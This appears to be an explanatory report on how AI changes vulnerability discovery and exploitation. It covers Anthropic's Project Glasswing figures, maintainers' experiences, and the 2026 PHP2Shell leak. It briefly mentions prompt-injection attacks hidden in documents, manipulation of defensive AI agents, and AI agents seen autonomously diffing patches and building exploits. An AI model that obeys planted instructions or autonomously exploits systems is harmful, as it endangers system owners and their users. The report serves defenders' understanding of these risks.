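Doubling the repair rate prevents as many break-ins as doubling the discovery rate, because an attack is less profitable when the attacker has less time inside the system. Doubling the repair rate also halves the length of the break-ins that do occur. Doubling both rates deters the attacker completely, even though the system may still contain weaknesses.

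A defender may rationally choose not to go that far. Suppose each unit of time under attack costs the defender 8, and its repair rate stays at 1. If a unit of discovery costs 1 or less, the defender should buy enough to deter the attacker. Between 1 and 2, it should buy some and accept the remaining attacks. Above 2, it should buy nothing more. The calculation counts only the defender's own losses, so a company that ignores the harm to its customers will spend less than they would want.

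Cheaper attacks are harder to deter. If the attacker's costs fall to an eighth, deterrence requires the product of the two rates to be eight times as high. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples with attacks this cheap, the defender does best by spending all the extra money on faster repair. The average time under attack is then 0.30 and the defender's total cost is 4.10, compared with 0.79 and 6.57 for a defender who can invest only in discovery. If AI lowers the cost of attack more than the cost of defence, recovering quickly may become more valuable than finding a few more flaws.

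The game has important limits. Majumdar and Chavan designed it for attacks on AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads, not for software flaws in general. They chose the numbers for illustration rather than fitting them to data on real attacks. The set of possible attacks on an AI system may also keep growing, for instance as the system handles longer conversations. Defenders can then block every particular attack eventually and still have some other attack open at any given time.

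The attacker in the game also cares only about profit and gains steadily for as long as it has access. But a thief who copies a database in the first few minutes already has most of what they want, so faster repair would do less to discourage them. Deterrence also works poorly if the attacker pays little for its search, as might be true of an AI running on stolen computers.

### Beyond the search for flaws

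Finding flaws is only part of the contest. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments that hacking favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. He also examined 48 claims about what makes conflict between hackers distinctive. He considered how AI might affect each one at several levels of ability, from the systems of early 2025 to ones far beyond human experts.

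Lohn identified 44 likely effects of AI, some of which would help attackers and others defenders, and concluded that they do not add up to a single answer. He calls his judgments preliminary. They rest on reasoning about each argument, and he did not try to measure the effects or weigh them against one another. He wrote before AI models completed the long simulated attacks of 2026, so some abilities he treated as future possibilities now exist, at least in tests.

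Several of his points explain why equal access to AI would not make the two sides equal. During an intrusion, defenders can run powerful models on their own computers with all the data they need. An attacker's AI has to work with limited resources on the victim's machines or send data to computers elsewhere, and either can reveal it. On the other hand, attackers would gain more from what AI can teach them about specialised equipment, such as factory control systems, because the defenders already understand it.

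Defenders also need permission for many of their actions, while attackers don't. A security team may need approval to buy a tool, wipe an infected computer or shut down a program that people are using. If AI speeds up the technical work but not the approvals, attackers benefit more. Organisations could let their defensive AI do more without approval, but its mistakes could then disrupt their work, and an attacker might trick it into causing disruption.

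If one model writes much of the world's code, it may repeat the same mistake in many programs. An attacker who finds the mistake could exploit it in all of them, while defenders would have to fix each program. Lohn suggests that developers could reduce this risk by telling models to vary their designs. AI agents also add weaknesses to the systems that use them, because people can manipulate the agents with misleading inputs.

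Defenders may gain the most where skilled people are scarce. Large companies already employ experts to secure their most important products, but smaller companies and volunteers who maintain free software often lack them. Much of the security work they leave undone is more tedious than difficult, so even fairly modest AI could do a lot of it. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* concludes that defenders can take steps to shift the balance in their favour.

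Defenders can also protect themselves without finding flaws first, by keeping a system off the network if connecting it is too risky or by removing a feature they cannot protect. Lohn thinks AI could help them make that choice by mapping everything they run and attacking it in tests before a real attacker does. It could also make disconnection more practical, since a device that has a capable model stored on it may need less information from the internet.

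## What automated search has changed compared with manual hacking

Until recently, people looked for flaws mainly by reading code or by fuzzing. An AI model does some of both. It reads the code, identifies a possible flaw, and runs the program to test for it. In 2026 this made it practical to search much more software thoroughly, and it produced suspected flaws far faster than people could check or repair them.

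### Three ways of searching

A human expert starts from the source code, or from the finished program if the source is secret, and chooses where to look. Because experts can work out what the programmer intended, they can find logic errors that never cause a crash, such as a login check that a user can skip. They are limited mainly by time, because one person can read only a small part of a large program. Turning a flaw into an exploit used to take an experienced professional further weeks or months, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

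Fuzzing needs a program that runs and some sample inputs. Once an engineer has set it up, it can run for years with little attention. The Atlantic Council notes that Google's OSS-Fuzz has tested critical open-source projects continuously since 2016. A crash is good evidence of a fault, so false alarms are fairly rare, although many crashes have the same cause and some are harmless. Fuzzing usually misses errors that don't disrupt the running program.

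Fuzzing can also miss a flaw in code that it runs constantly. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated tests had run five million times. Running a line tests it only with the values the program holds at that moment. If a flaw appeared for just one value in 4.3 billion, five million random tries would have about a 0.1 percent chance of triggering it. Many fuzzers favour inputs that reach new code, but this doesn't help them find a flaw in a line they have already reached.

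According to VentureBeat, an early version of Anthropic's AI search found more than 500 flaws. Researchers put Claude in an isolated virtual machine with ordinary analysis tools and gave it no specialised instructions. They focused on memory corruption, in which a program damages its own memory, because monitoring software can confirm such errors objectively. Claude removed duplicates and ranked its findings before any person looked at them. In Anthropic's newer tools, one step maps the code and several subagents scan parts of it.

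AI search also finds flaws other than memory errors. These make up about a quarter of the records that Anthropic (2026) has published in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and include faulty permission checks and weak cryptography. A fuzzer would rarely detect them, because the program keeps running normally.

| | Human expert | Fuzzing | AI model that reads and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
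| Starting material | Source code or finished program | Running program and sample inputs | Source code and an isolated machine |
| Human labour | Skilled work throughout | Set-up, then sorting of crashes | Little during the search, much afterwards |
| Coverage | Small areas that the expert chooses | Code that the inputs reach | Whole projects, but with no guarantee of completeness |
| Flaws it finds best | Errors of logic and unusual combinations | Errors that cause crashes | Memory errors and many errors of logic |
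| Flaws it often misses | Those in code nobody has time to read | Those that cause no visible failure | Hard to know until a better search finds them |
| False alarms | Depend on the expert | Few, but many repeats | Few in some projects, most reports in others |
| Main cost per confirmed flaw | Expert time | Set-up and computing | Checking the results |

### What a confirmed flaw costs

Suppose an AI scan costs $1,000 and produces 20 suspected flaws, and paying an expert to check each one costs $500. Each confirmed flaw then costs about $610 if 90 percent are real, and about $2,290 if only 24 percent are. Making the scan free would save only 9 percent in either case, because most of the money goes on checking.

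Better evidence can reduce that cost. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, says an engineer can verify a report immediately if it includes a real exploit. If such evidence cut the cost of each check from $500 to $50, a confirmed flaw in the first example would cost about $110.

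Measured costs are scarce. An editorial in the Times Leader reports that a Microsoft AI tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60, on average, to verify each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. This second-hand figure covers only checking a suspected flaw, so each confirmed flaw costs more. If one suspected flaw in ten were real, the checks alone would cost $36 per confirmed flaw. The search, any human review and the repair would add to that.

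A model's price gives some idea of what a search costs. Anthropic charged participants who had used up their free credits for Mythos Preview $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At those prices, a scan that read ten million tokens and wrote one million would cost $375.

### Project Glasswing

The largest public test of AI search began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had one as capable. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million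 in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants. Anthropic did not name them, but SecurityWeek cites a Financial Times report that they included Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. In August, Anthropic offered another $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October, it merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals.

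The project has two parts, and their results are easy to confuse. In the first, partners search their own software for flaws. In the second, Anthropic searches open-source projects and reports flaws to the maintainers, who look after the code and are often volunteers.

In its progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the false-alarm rate to be better than that of human testers.

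By July, the partners' total had reached at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities, including more than 33,000 high or critical ones. Todd explains in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that this number comes from a survey of some of the partners, and that fewer than half of them disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Outsiders cannot tell how strictly each partner checked its findings or how much of the danger is gone.

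### From candidates to patches

Anthropic publishes much more about the open-source part. Claude first produces candidates, which are crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has reviewed. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce a candidate, assesses its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some candidates directly to maintainers without this check, often because the maintainers have asked for all of them.

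The numbers fall sharply from one stage to the next, as Anthropic's totals for 2 November 2026 show.

| Stage | Total | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Suspected flaws before any review |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside firms have assessed |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings that maintainers have received, 3,225 of them without outside review |
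| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which maintainers have responded |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |

The firms therefore confirmed 94.2 percent of the candidates they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most severe. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines "confirmed" broadly, to include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code.

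Reviewers also lower many of Claude's severity ratings. As of May, outside firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real, but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4 percent) were high or critical.

Automated search finds possible vulnerabilities faster than people have been able to review them. On 8 October, Anthropic reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Less than four weeks later, there were almost 9,000 more candidates, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more.

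On 22 May, maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 6 percent, according to dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November the share had risen to 12 percent. Both percentages include recent reports that maintainers had barely had time to read, and Anthropic may miss fixes that projects release without an announcement.

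Recent reports are only part of the backlog, though. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from the first 1,596 reports, about 60 percent of those reports would still have no known patch more than five months later. Some of the unpatched reports were probably duplicates or false alarms, but several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they severely lacked capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

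Companies that search their own code seem to repair it faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, business customers used a public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies being able to fix their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. Money can help with the shortage of people to make open-source repairs more directly than a better search model can. In March, several AI and technology companies gave $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers sort reports and fix flaws.

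In the model of competing search, a flaw that a defender has found but not fixed still counts as open, so the 629 patches matter far more than the 37,966 candidates.

### The audit of Anthropic's ledger

VulnCheck, a security company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has checked these claims against Anthropic's public ledger. Each entry begins as a hash, a short code computed from the full description of a flaw. Nobody can reconstruct the description from the hash, so the entry doesn't reveal the flaw to attackers. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. The ledger can therefore show that Anthropic had recorded a finding earlier, but not that the finding is a real vulnerability.

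VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the ledger as it stood on 2 November. It had 7,349 entries, 19.4 percent of the candidates, and most did not yet reveal the flaw. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates. (VulnCheck also gives 1,670 duplicates, but only 1,654 fits the total.) Another 4,866 were with maintainers, and Anthropic had not yet reported the remaining 193.

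VulnCheck calls the result a staggering failure and emphasises that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. But Anthropic's dashboard gained 208 patches over about the same period, rising from 421 to 629. Anthropic has not fully explained why its two records differ. The ledger shows fixes for about 4 percent of the flaws reported to maintainers, and the dashboard shows fixes for about 12 percent. Either figure is a fairer measure of repair than 217 out of 37,966, because maintainers have never seen most of the candidates.

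In Anthropic's ledger, "duplicate" means that Claude found the same bug twice. If someone else had already reported the flaw, Anthropic would mark the entry as withdrawn. These definitions contradict VulnCheck's audit, which argues that duplicates multiplied because other people found and fixed the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting.

Duplicates make up 23 percent of the ledger, so the 37,966 candidates probably represent considerably fewer separate flaws. The duplicates also help explain how the confirmation rate can be 94.2 percent when so many entries were discarded, since the firms count a second report of a real flaw as real.

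VulnCheck's earlier audit is better evidence that delay has a downside. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Among the flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way.

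Security expert Bruce Schneier raised different objections in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026). He complained that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed wrong, and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because attackers could use them. The usual practice is to wait 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. But this doesn't fully answer Schneier, because Anthropic could publish more about how much each search cost, what other models found in the same code and how its totals fit together without exposing any of the flaws. Without that information, Glasswing is good evidence that AI can find many real flaws, but weak evidence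 that finding them required one particular model.

### What the maintainers received

In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects a free service, OSS Scanner, which sends the model's reports directly to maintainers who sign up. Each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and may include a patch. Anthropic's reviewers do not check these reports first, so maintainers have to check them themselves.

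Before the launch, professional testers assessed 97 findings rated high or critical from 48 projects. They judged 85 valid and new, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one wrong. Maintainers' experiences have varied much more. The encryption project wolfSSL received 74 reports and found only two false, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). Five of the 74 received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

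The file transfer tool curl had a very different result. By early November, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports, of which 34 were public. The project decided that 19 of the public reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. Only 24 percent of the 25 public reports it had assessed were vulnerabilities.

A security firm may confirm that a program misbehaves as a report describes, but a maintainer also asks whether an attacker could cause this in normal use and whether the project ever promised to prevent it. For example, a crash may not count as a vulnerability if only the computer's administrator can trigger it. Maintainers can tell OSS Scanner which inputs to treat as hostile, which might remove some such reports.

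The share of valid reports also doesn't measure how valuable the best one is. Stenberg credited the scanner with helping to find one of the most serious vulnerabilities in curl in recent years. Because so many other programs rely on curl, one such discovery could justify dozens of false alarms, if the maintainers have time to read them all.

Stenberg also argues that the flaws AI models find tend to be exotic and hard for attackers to use. That is plausible for curl, where people have searched for years and few easy flaws are likely to remain, but it may be less true of neglected software. Some of the flaws Anthropic has published in other software let a stranger bypass a login, which would be useful to almost any attacker. A flaw too awkward for a person to exploit may also become practical if a model can do the work in hours, although attackers have so far used very few of the flaws AI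 has found.

### Firefox before and after Mythos

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, can both find and fix flaws in its own code, so its results are free of much of the uncertainty about open-source repairs. According to Mozilla's account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Firefox 148 included 22 security fixes from a search with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview.

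The newer model found about 12 times as many flaws as the earlier one, but this compares two AI models, so it does not measure the gain over human search. Mozilla may also have spent more on the second search or covered more of the browser. Still, the newer model found hundreds of flaws in a program that an earlier model had already helped to search, so the first search clearly missed many.

According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla wrote that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer for Firefox, concluded that the defects are finite and that defenders can finally find them all. Mozilla's observation gives his conclusion some support, because it suggests that Mythos searched more thoroughly for familiar kinds of flaw and didn't discover new kinds. But it doesn't show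 how many familiar flaws are left.

### Changes of degree and changes of kind

Schneier and his co-authors argue in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI can be useful to hackers even if it surpasses people in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. These four have changed by very different amounts.

Automated search has so far changed the sophistication of attacks only in degree. Mythos Preview combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine, and Anthropic reports that it did so without human guidance. Skilled people could already build attacks of this kind, and Mozilla's experience suggests that they could also find the individual flaws. But the person who starts the search no longer needs that skill, so an organisation without an expert can pay for a few hours of computing instead of hiring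 one.

Automated search is also faster, which is mostly a difference of degree. In August 2025, seven teams in an AI contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. Exploits that took weeks or months to develop can now take hours. The difference becomes one of kind only when attackers outpace a defence that relied on them being slow, such as installing updates monthly.

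More fundamentally, automated search widens the range of software that gets examined for flaws. Old libraries and obscure business programs had escaped attack mainly because searching them was not worth an expert's time. Automation removes that protection, but it also gives the owners their first realistic chance to look for flaws themselves.

Finding flaws used to limit how fast software improved, but with automated search, many projects now have more reports than they can handle. In 2025, the security company XBOW used AI to submit more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months and reached the top of the US rankings on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws. Oracle's July 2026 update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026).

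Attackers don't face the same shortage, because they can try one candidate after another, ignore those that fail and stop at the first that works. A maintainer has to check every report, decide whether it matters and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Anthropic's unreviewed candidates are secret, but the flaws behind them are in public code, where anyone with a comparable model can look for them.

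## Why a flaw that has been found and fixed can still be used

Even when defenders find and fix a flaw before any attacker knows of it, attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was and use it against everyone who has not updated. This happened in October 2026 with PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites.

### From report to installation

Repairing a flaw takes five steps. Someone reports it, the developers check the report, write a fix and release it, and the owners of affected machines install it. In *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which funds work on the PHP programming language, calls a private report a head start, because the developers learn of the problem before the public does.

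PHP's developers face the same surge of AI-generated reports as other open-source projects. The PHP Foundation (2026) noted in July that its developers must assess every one, including duplicates and false alarms. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026) reports that between July and October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, repeated or impossible to reproduce. The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). In September it temporarily took on another developer to help with the backlog. Some reports that describe no vulnerability still lead to repairs that make PHP sturdier and prevent later reports about the same code, as the Foundation explains in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (2026).

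Writing the fix can take far longer than finding the flaw. A PHP developer noticed signs of the problem behind one of the October flaws in 2024. Nobody knew how to attack it then, so the team gave priority to other work. Some of the possible fixes could also have broken existing programs or made it easier to knock websites offline. According to @IT, the security team tried to reach agreement among the developers but could not choose between the proposals and stalled. The Foundation later called this a structural failure and began changing its rules so that a majority vote can settle such disputes. The fix became urgent on 11 August 2026, when researchers showed that an attacker could use the problem to take over a server, but it took another 71 days to reach the public.

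Before releasing a patch, developers often give it to companies that package the software for others, so that updates are ready everywhere at the same moment. Everyone involved agrees to an embargo, keeping the details secret until a set time. Sharing the patch early with more companies lets more machines update promptly, but also means more people could leak it.

### The race that a release starts

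An attacker who has both the old and new versions of a program can compare them to see which code the developers changed, and therefore roughly where the flaw was. This works even if the developers don't describe the flaw publicly. The attacker then only has to work out why a few lines needed changing, rather than search the whole program.

Suppose nobody outside the project knew about a flaw before its fix came out. If attackers then take time E to build an exploit and an owner takes time I to install the fix, the owner is exposed for I − E, or not at all if the owner installs the fix first.

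| Owner installs the fix after | Exposure if an exploit takes 30 days | Exposure if it takes 3 days | Exposure if it takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | None | None | 18 hours |
| 14 days | None | 11 days | 13 days 18 hours |
| 60 days | 30 days | 57 days | 59 days 18 hours |

When attackers needed a month to write an exploit after a fix was released, an owner who updated every two weeks was safe. When they need only six hours, the same owner is open to attack for almost the whole two weeks. Writing the fix faster does not shorten this exposure, which begins only after the release. Once exploits take only hours, attackers also gain little from speeding up further, because nearly all the exposure comes from slow installation.

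Google has found an attacker automating this comparison. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes an exposed server on which several AI agents examined software updates, compared code from before and after security patches, built exploits and could launch them without human help. Google described this as the first observed attack in which an AI system discovered and exploited vulnerabilities independently. But finding a flaw from its patch is easier than finding a new one, because a developer has already found it.

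Attackers could exploit newly fixed flaws quickly even before the current AI models existed. PHP's developers fixed a different flaw, which affected only Windows users, on 7 June 2024. Researchers published a demonstration exploit the next day, and a ransomware group was using the flaw within 48 hours of the fix, according to CNews' *Исправленная «дыра» в PHP внезапно стала предметом массовой эксплуатации* (2025). Attackers were still trying to exploit it in January 2025, when one network of decoy servers recorded attempts from 1,089 internet addresses. In February the attacks grew sharply and apparently became automated. AI shortens a delay that was already short for some flaws, and makes similar speed possible for flaws that would once have taken weeks of expert work to exploit.

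### How researchers found the PHP flaws

In October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Accounts differ on who found them.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) follows OpenAI's chronology, in which Calif, a Californian security firm, began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July at the Foundation's request. One of Calif's researchers identified an exploitable vulnerability on 11 August, and OpenAI's researchers did so later that day. Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) also reports that Calif and OpenAI flagged the flaws independently on the same day. Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, credits only Calif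 with the August discovery and adds that Wiz, a Google-owned security company, found the flaws independently weeks later.

Wiz's own account starts earlier, in early August, when one of its researchers asked an AI agent to check whether a weakness in WordPress, a popular program for building websites, also affected a similar program called Drupal. Eight hours later the agent reported that Drupal was not affected, but that there was a problem in PHP itself. The researcher first assumed that the model was wrong, and his team needed several more days to understand and reproduce the problem, according to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which relies on reporting by TIME.

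According to @IT, Wiz sent its report to PHP's developers on 24 August, so the accounts are compatible if Wiz noticed a problem at about the same time as Calif but reported it two weeks later. Calif and OpenAI have the earliest dated reports, but it is unclear who noticed a problem first. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes a consultant who dates the original bug to 2004, but several other accounts date its discovery to 2024.

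Three teams found related flaws within weeks of one another, after years in which nobody had worked out how to exploit them. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used both that model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Dense search should produce this kind of overlap. It also means an attacker with a similar model might have found the flaws during the 71 days before the fix.

### The leak

The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October at 14:00 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The table combines the Foundation's account, reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), with Amazon's observations, quoted in Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026).

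| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to use the flaws against one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread on a forum and social media, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's developers publish an advance notice and bring the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack |
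| 21 October, about 02:00 | The earliest of several demonstration exploits that Amazon found that day appears |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's developers release the fix |

A self-employed consultant was one of the first people to post the catalogue numbers, because he wanted to warn others to prepare. He had asked his contact about an embargo and was told there was none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The advance notice was also meant to help owners prepare. It announced two critical fixes without identifying the flaws or the affected versions, so Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised administrators to assume that every installation could be affected.

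Calif deleted its video, but copies had already spread and helped others work out the attack. Chainguard's early release then let attackers examine the fix more than six hours before most owners could install it. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but defended the decision, telling POLITICO that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Others disputed this, according to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*.

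Amazon's record of 17 October gives Lorenc some support, though it shows only an attempt against a decoy. Amazon could not tell how the attacker learned of the flaws. Somebody may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found them independently. The Foundation's director said nobody had reported any exploitation before the fix. That is consistent with Amazon's record only if "exploitation" means a successful break-in.

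In the exposure formula, E was negative because exploits existed about 12 hours before the fix. Even an owner who installed the fix the moment it came out would have been exposed for half a day, unless they had disconnected the server or protected it another way. The US National Security Agency told organisations to patch immediately or take vulnerable systems offline.

Many organisations disconnected their sites before the fix was available. The Dutch national cybersecurity centre, the Port of Rotterdam, many Dutch hospitals, Germany's federal IT provider and French local government offices took websites offline, according to TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026). In the United States, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis shut down its public economic database. These closures were mostly precautions and don't show that attackers had got in.

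### What happened after the fix

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the public announcement. It saw tens of thousands in the 45 minutes afterwards, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by that night. These figures count attempts, and one automated program can make many of them.

Successful attacks were much rarer. A day after the fix, the security firm Hunt.io told Reuters that the criminals it tracked did not seem to have built a working tool, The Indian Express reported. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) later reported that dozens of firewalls had been compromised and that suspected Chinese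 hackers had breached a network linked to the US government. Some early claims were wrong or unproven. For example, Palo Alto's own researchers withdrew a report that attackers had used the flaws to enter a European government's systems.

The number may be low partly because an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each server's exact configuration. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes this explanation to the security company Tenable, which also warned that one attack could work on many devices that share the same software. This warning would fit the pattern of compromised firewalls, since units of the same model run much the same software.

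Owners installed the fix quickly at first. The internet-scanning company Censys counted about 4.3 million updated services a day on 22 and 23 October, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that by the morning of 26 October the daily number had fallen to about 346,000, and 32.4 million services still showed a vulnerable version. By mid-November, according to Censys, more than half of the servers that had been exposed were still unpatched.

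The true number of vulnerable services is uncertain. Some suppliers install a fix without changing the version number, so Censys counts some protected services as vulnerable. But about 58 million other services hide their version, and an unknown share of those are vulnerable too.

PHP's developers handled a related flaw differently soon afterwards. According to the PHP project's *News Archive* (2026), the flaw required an unusual combination of settings, so the developers recommended switching off one feature and left the repair for the next regular release. This spared owners another emergency update but relied on them to read the advice.

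### How many flaws attackers actually use

The PHP flaws are unusual because most published flaws are never seen in an attack. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that newly published vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that only 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities published in 2026 had been seen in a real attack.

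The average number of vulnerabilities exploited each month rose from 10.5 to about 18. Zero-days, which Google Threat Intelligence Group defines as flaws that attackers used before a patch was public, rose from eight a month to 11. If the totals include these zero-days, then N-days, the flaws attackers first used after a patch, rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. This supports Google's suggestion that most of the growth came from N-days, possibly because AI helps attackers analyse patches and published exploits.

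Flaws discovered by AI seem more dangerous on average. Half of the ones Google identified would let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers often point their AI agents at critical systems. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in a remote access product from BeyondTrust, and a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication. Five more groups followed within a week. Google calls such cases an early indicator rather than an established trend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

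VulnCheck, whose audit criticized Anthropic's ledger, counts exploitation more broadly than Google does. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026) lists 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June. That is more than three times Google's total, over a shorter period, so the count depends heavily on who is monitoring and what they accept as evidence.

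Of 1,061 published vulnerabilities that people had found with AI tools, Garrity found evidence that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent. His figure for all vulnerabilities was 1.4 percent, so attackers used AI-found flaws about as often as flaws in general. Garrity takes the low rate as a strong sign that AI discovery has not yet led to a wave of AI-driven attacks, but such a rate is normal for published flaws and is weak evidence about AI in particular.

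### Whether the danger is overstated

One reason for calm is that discovery has grown much faster than exploitation. VulnCheck's ratio of exploited to published vulnerabilities fell from 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 1.4 percent a year later. PHP2Shell affected tens of millions of servers but led to few confirmed break-ins. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam judged it more likely that AI is not yet good enough to find important zero-days widely than that attackers are using it to find many without anyone noticing.

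A fall in the percentage of published flaws that attackers exploit is weak reassurance, though, because AI has increased the number of published flaws. If published flaws double and exploited flaws rise by half, the percentage falls by a quarter even though there are more attacks to deal with. The totals also count flaws rather than victims, so PHP2Shell adds two no matter how many servers attackers break into.

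Exploitation may also lag behind discovery. Many AI-found flaws are still secret, and Garrity counted only 27 patches for 1,611 AI-discovered findings by 21 July. The race that begins when a fix is published has not started for the rest. The largest wave of attacks on the 2024 PHP flaw came months after it was fixed, and attackers in Bilge and Dumitraş's older study had typically used zero-days for months before disclosure. Recent totals are therefore likely to grow as investigators discover past break-ins.

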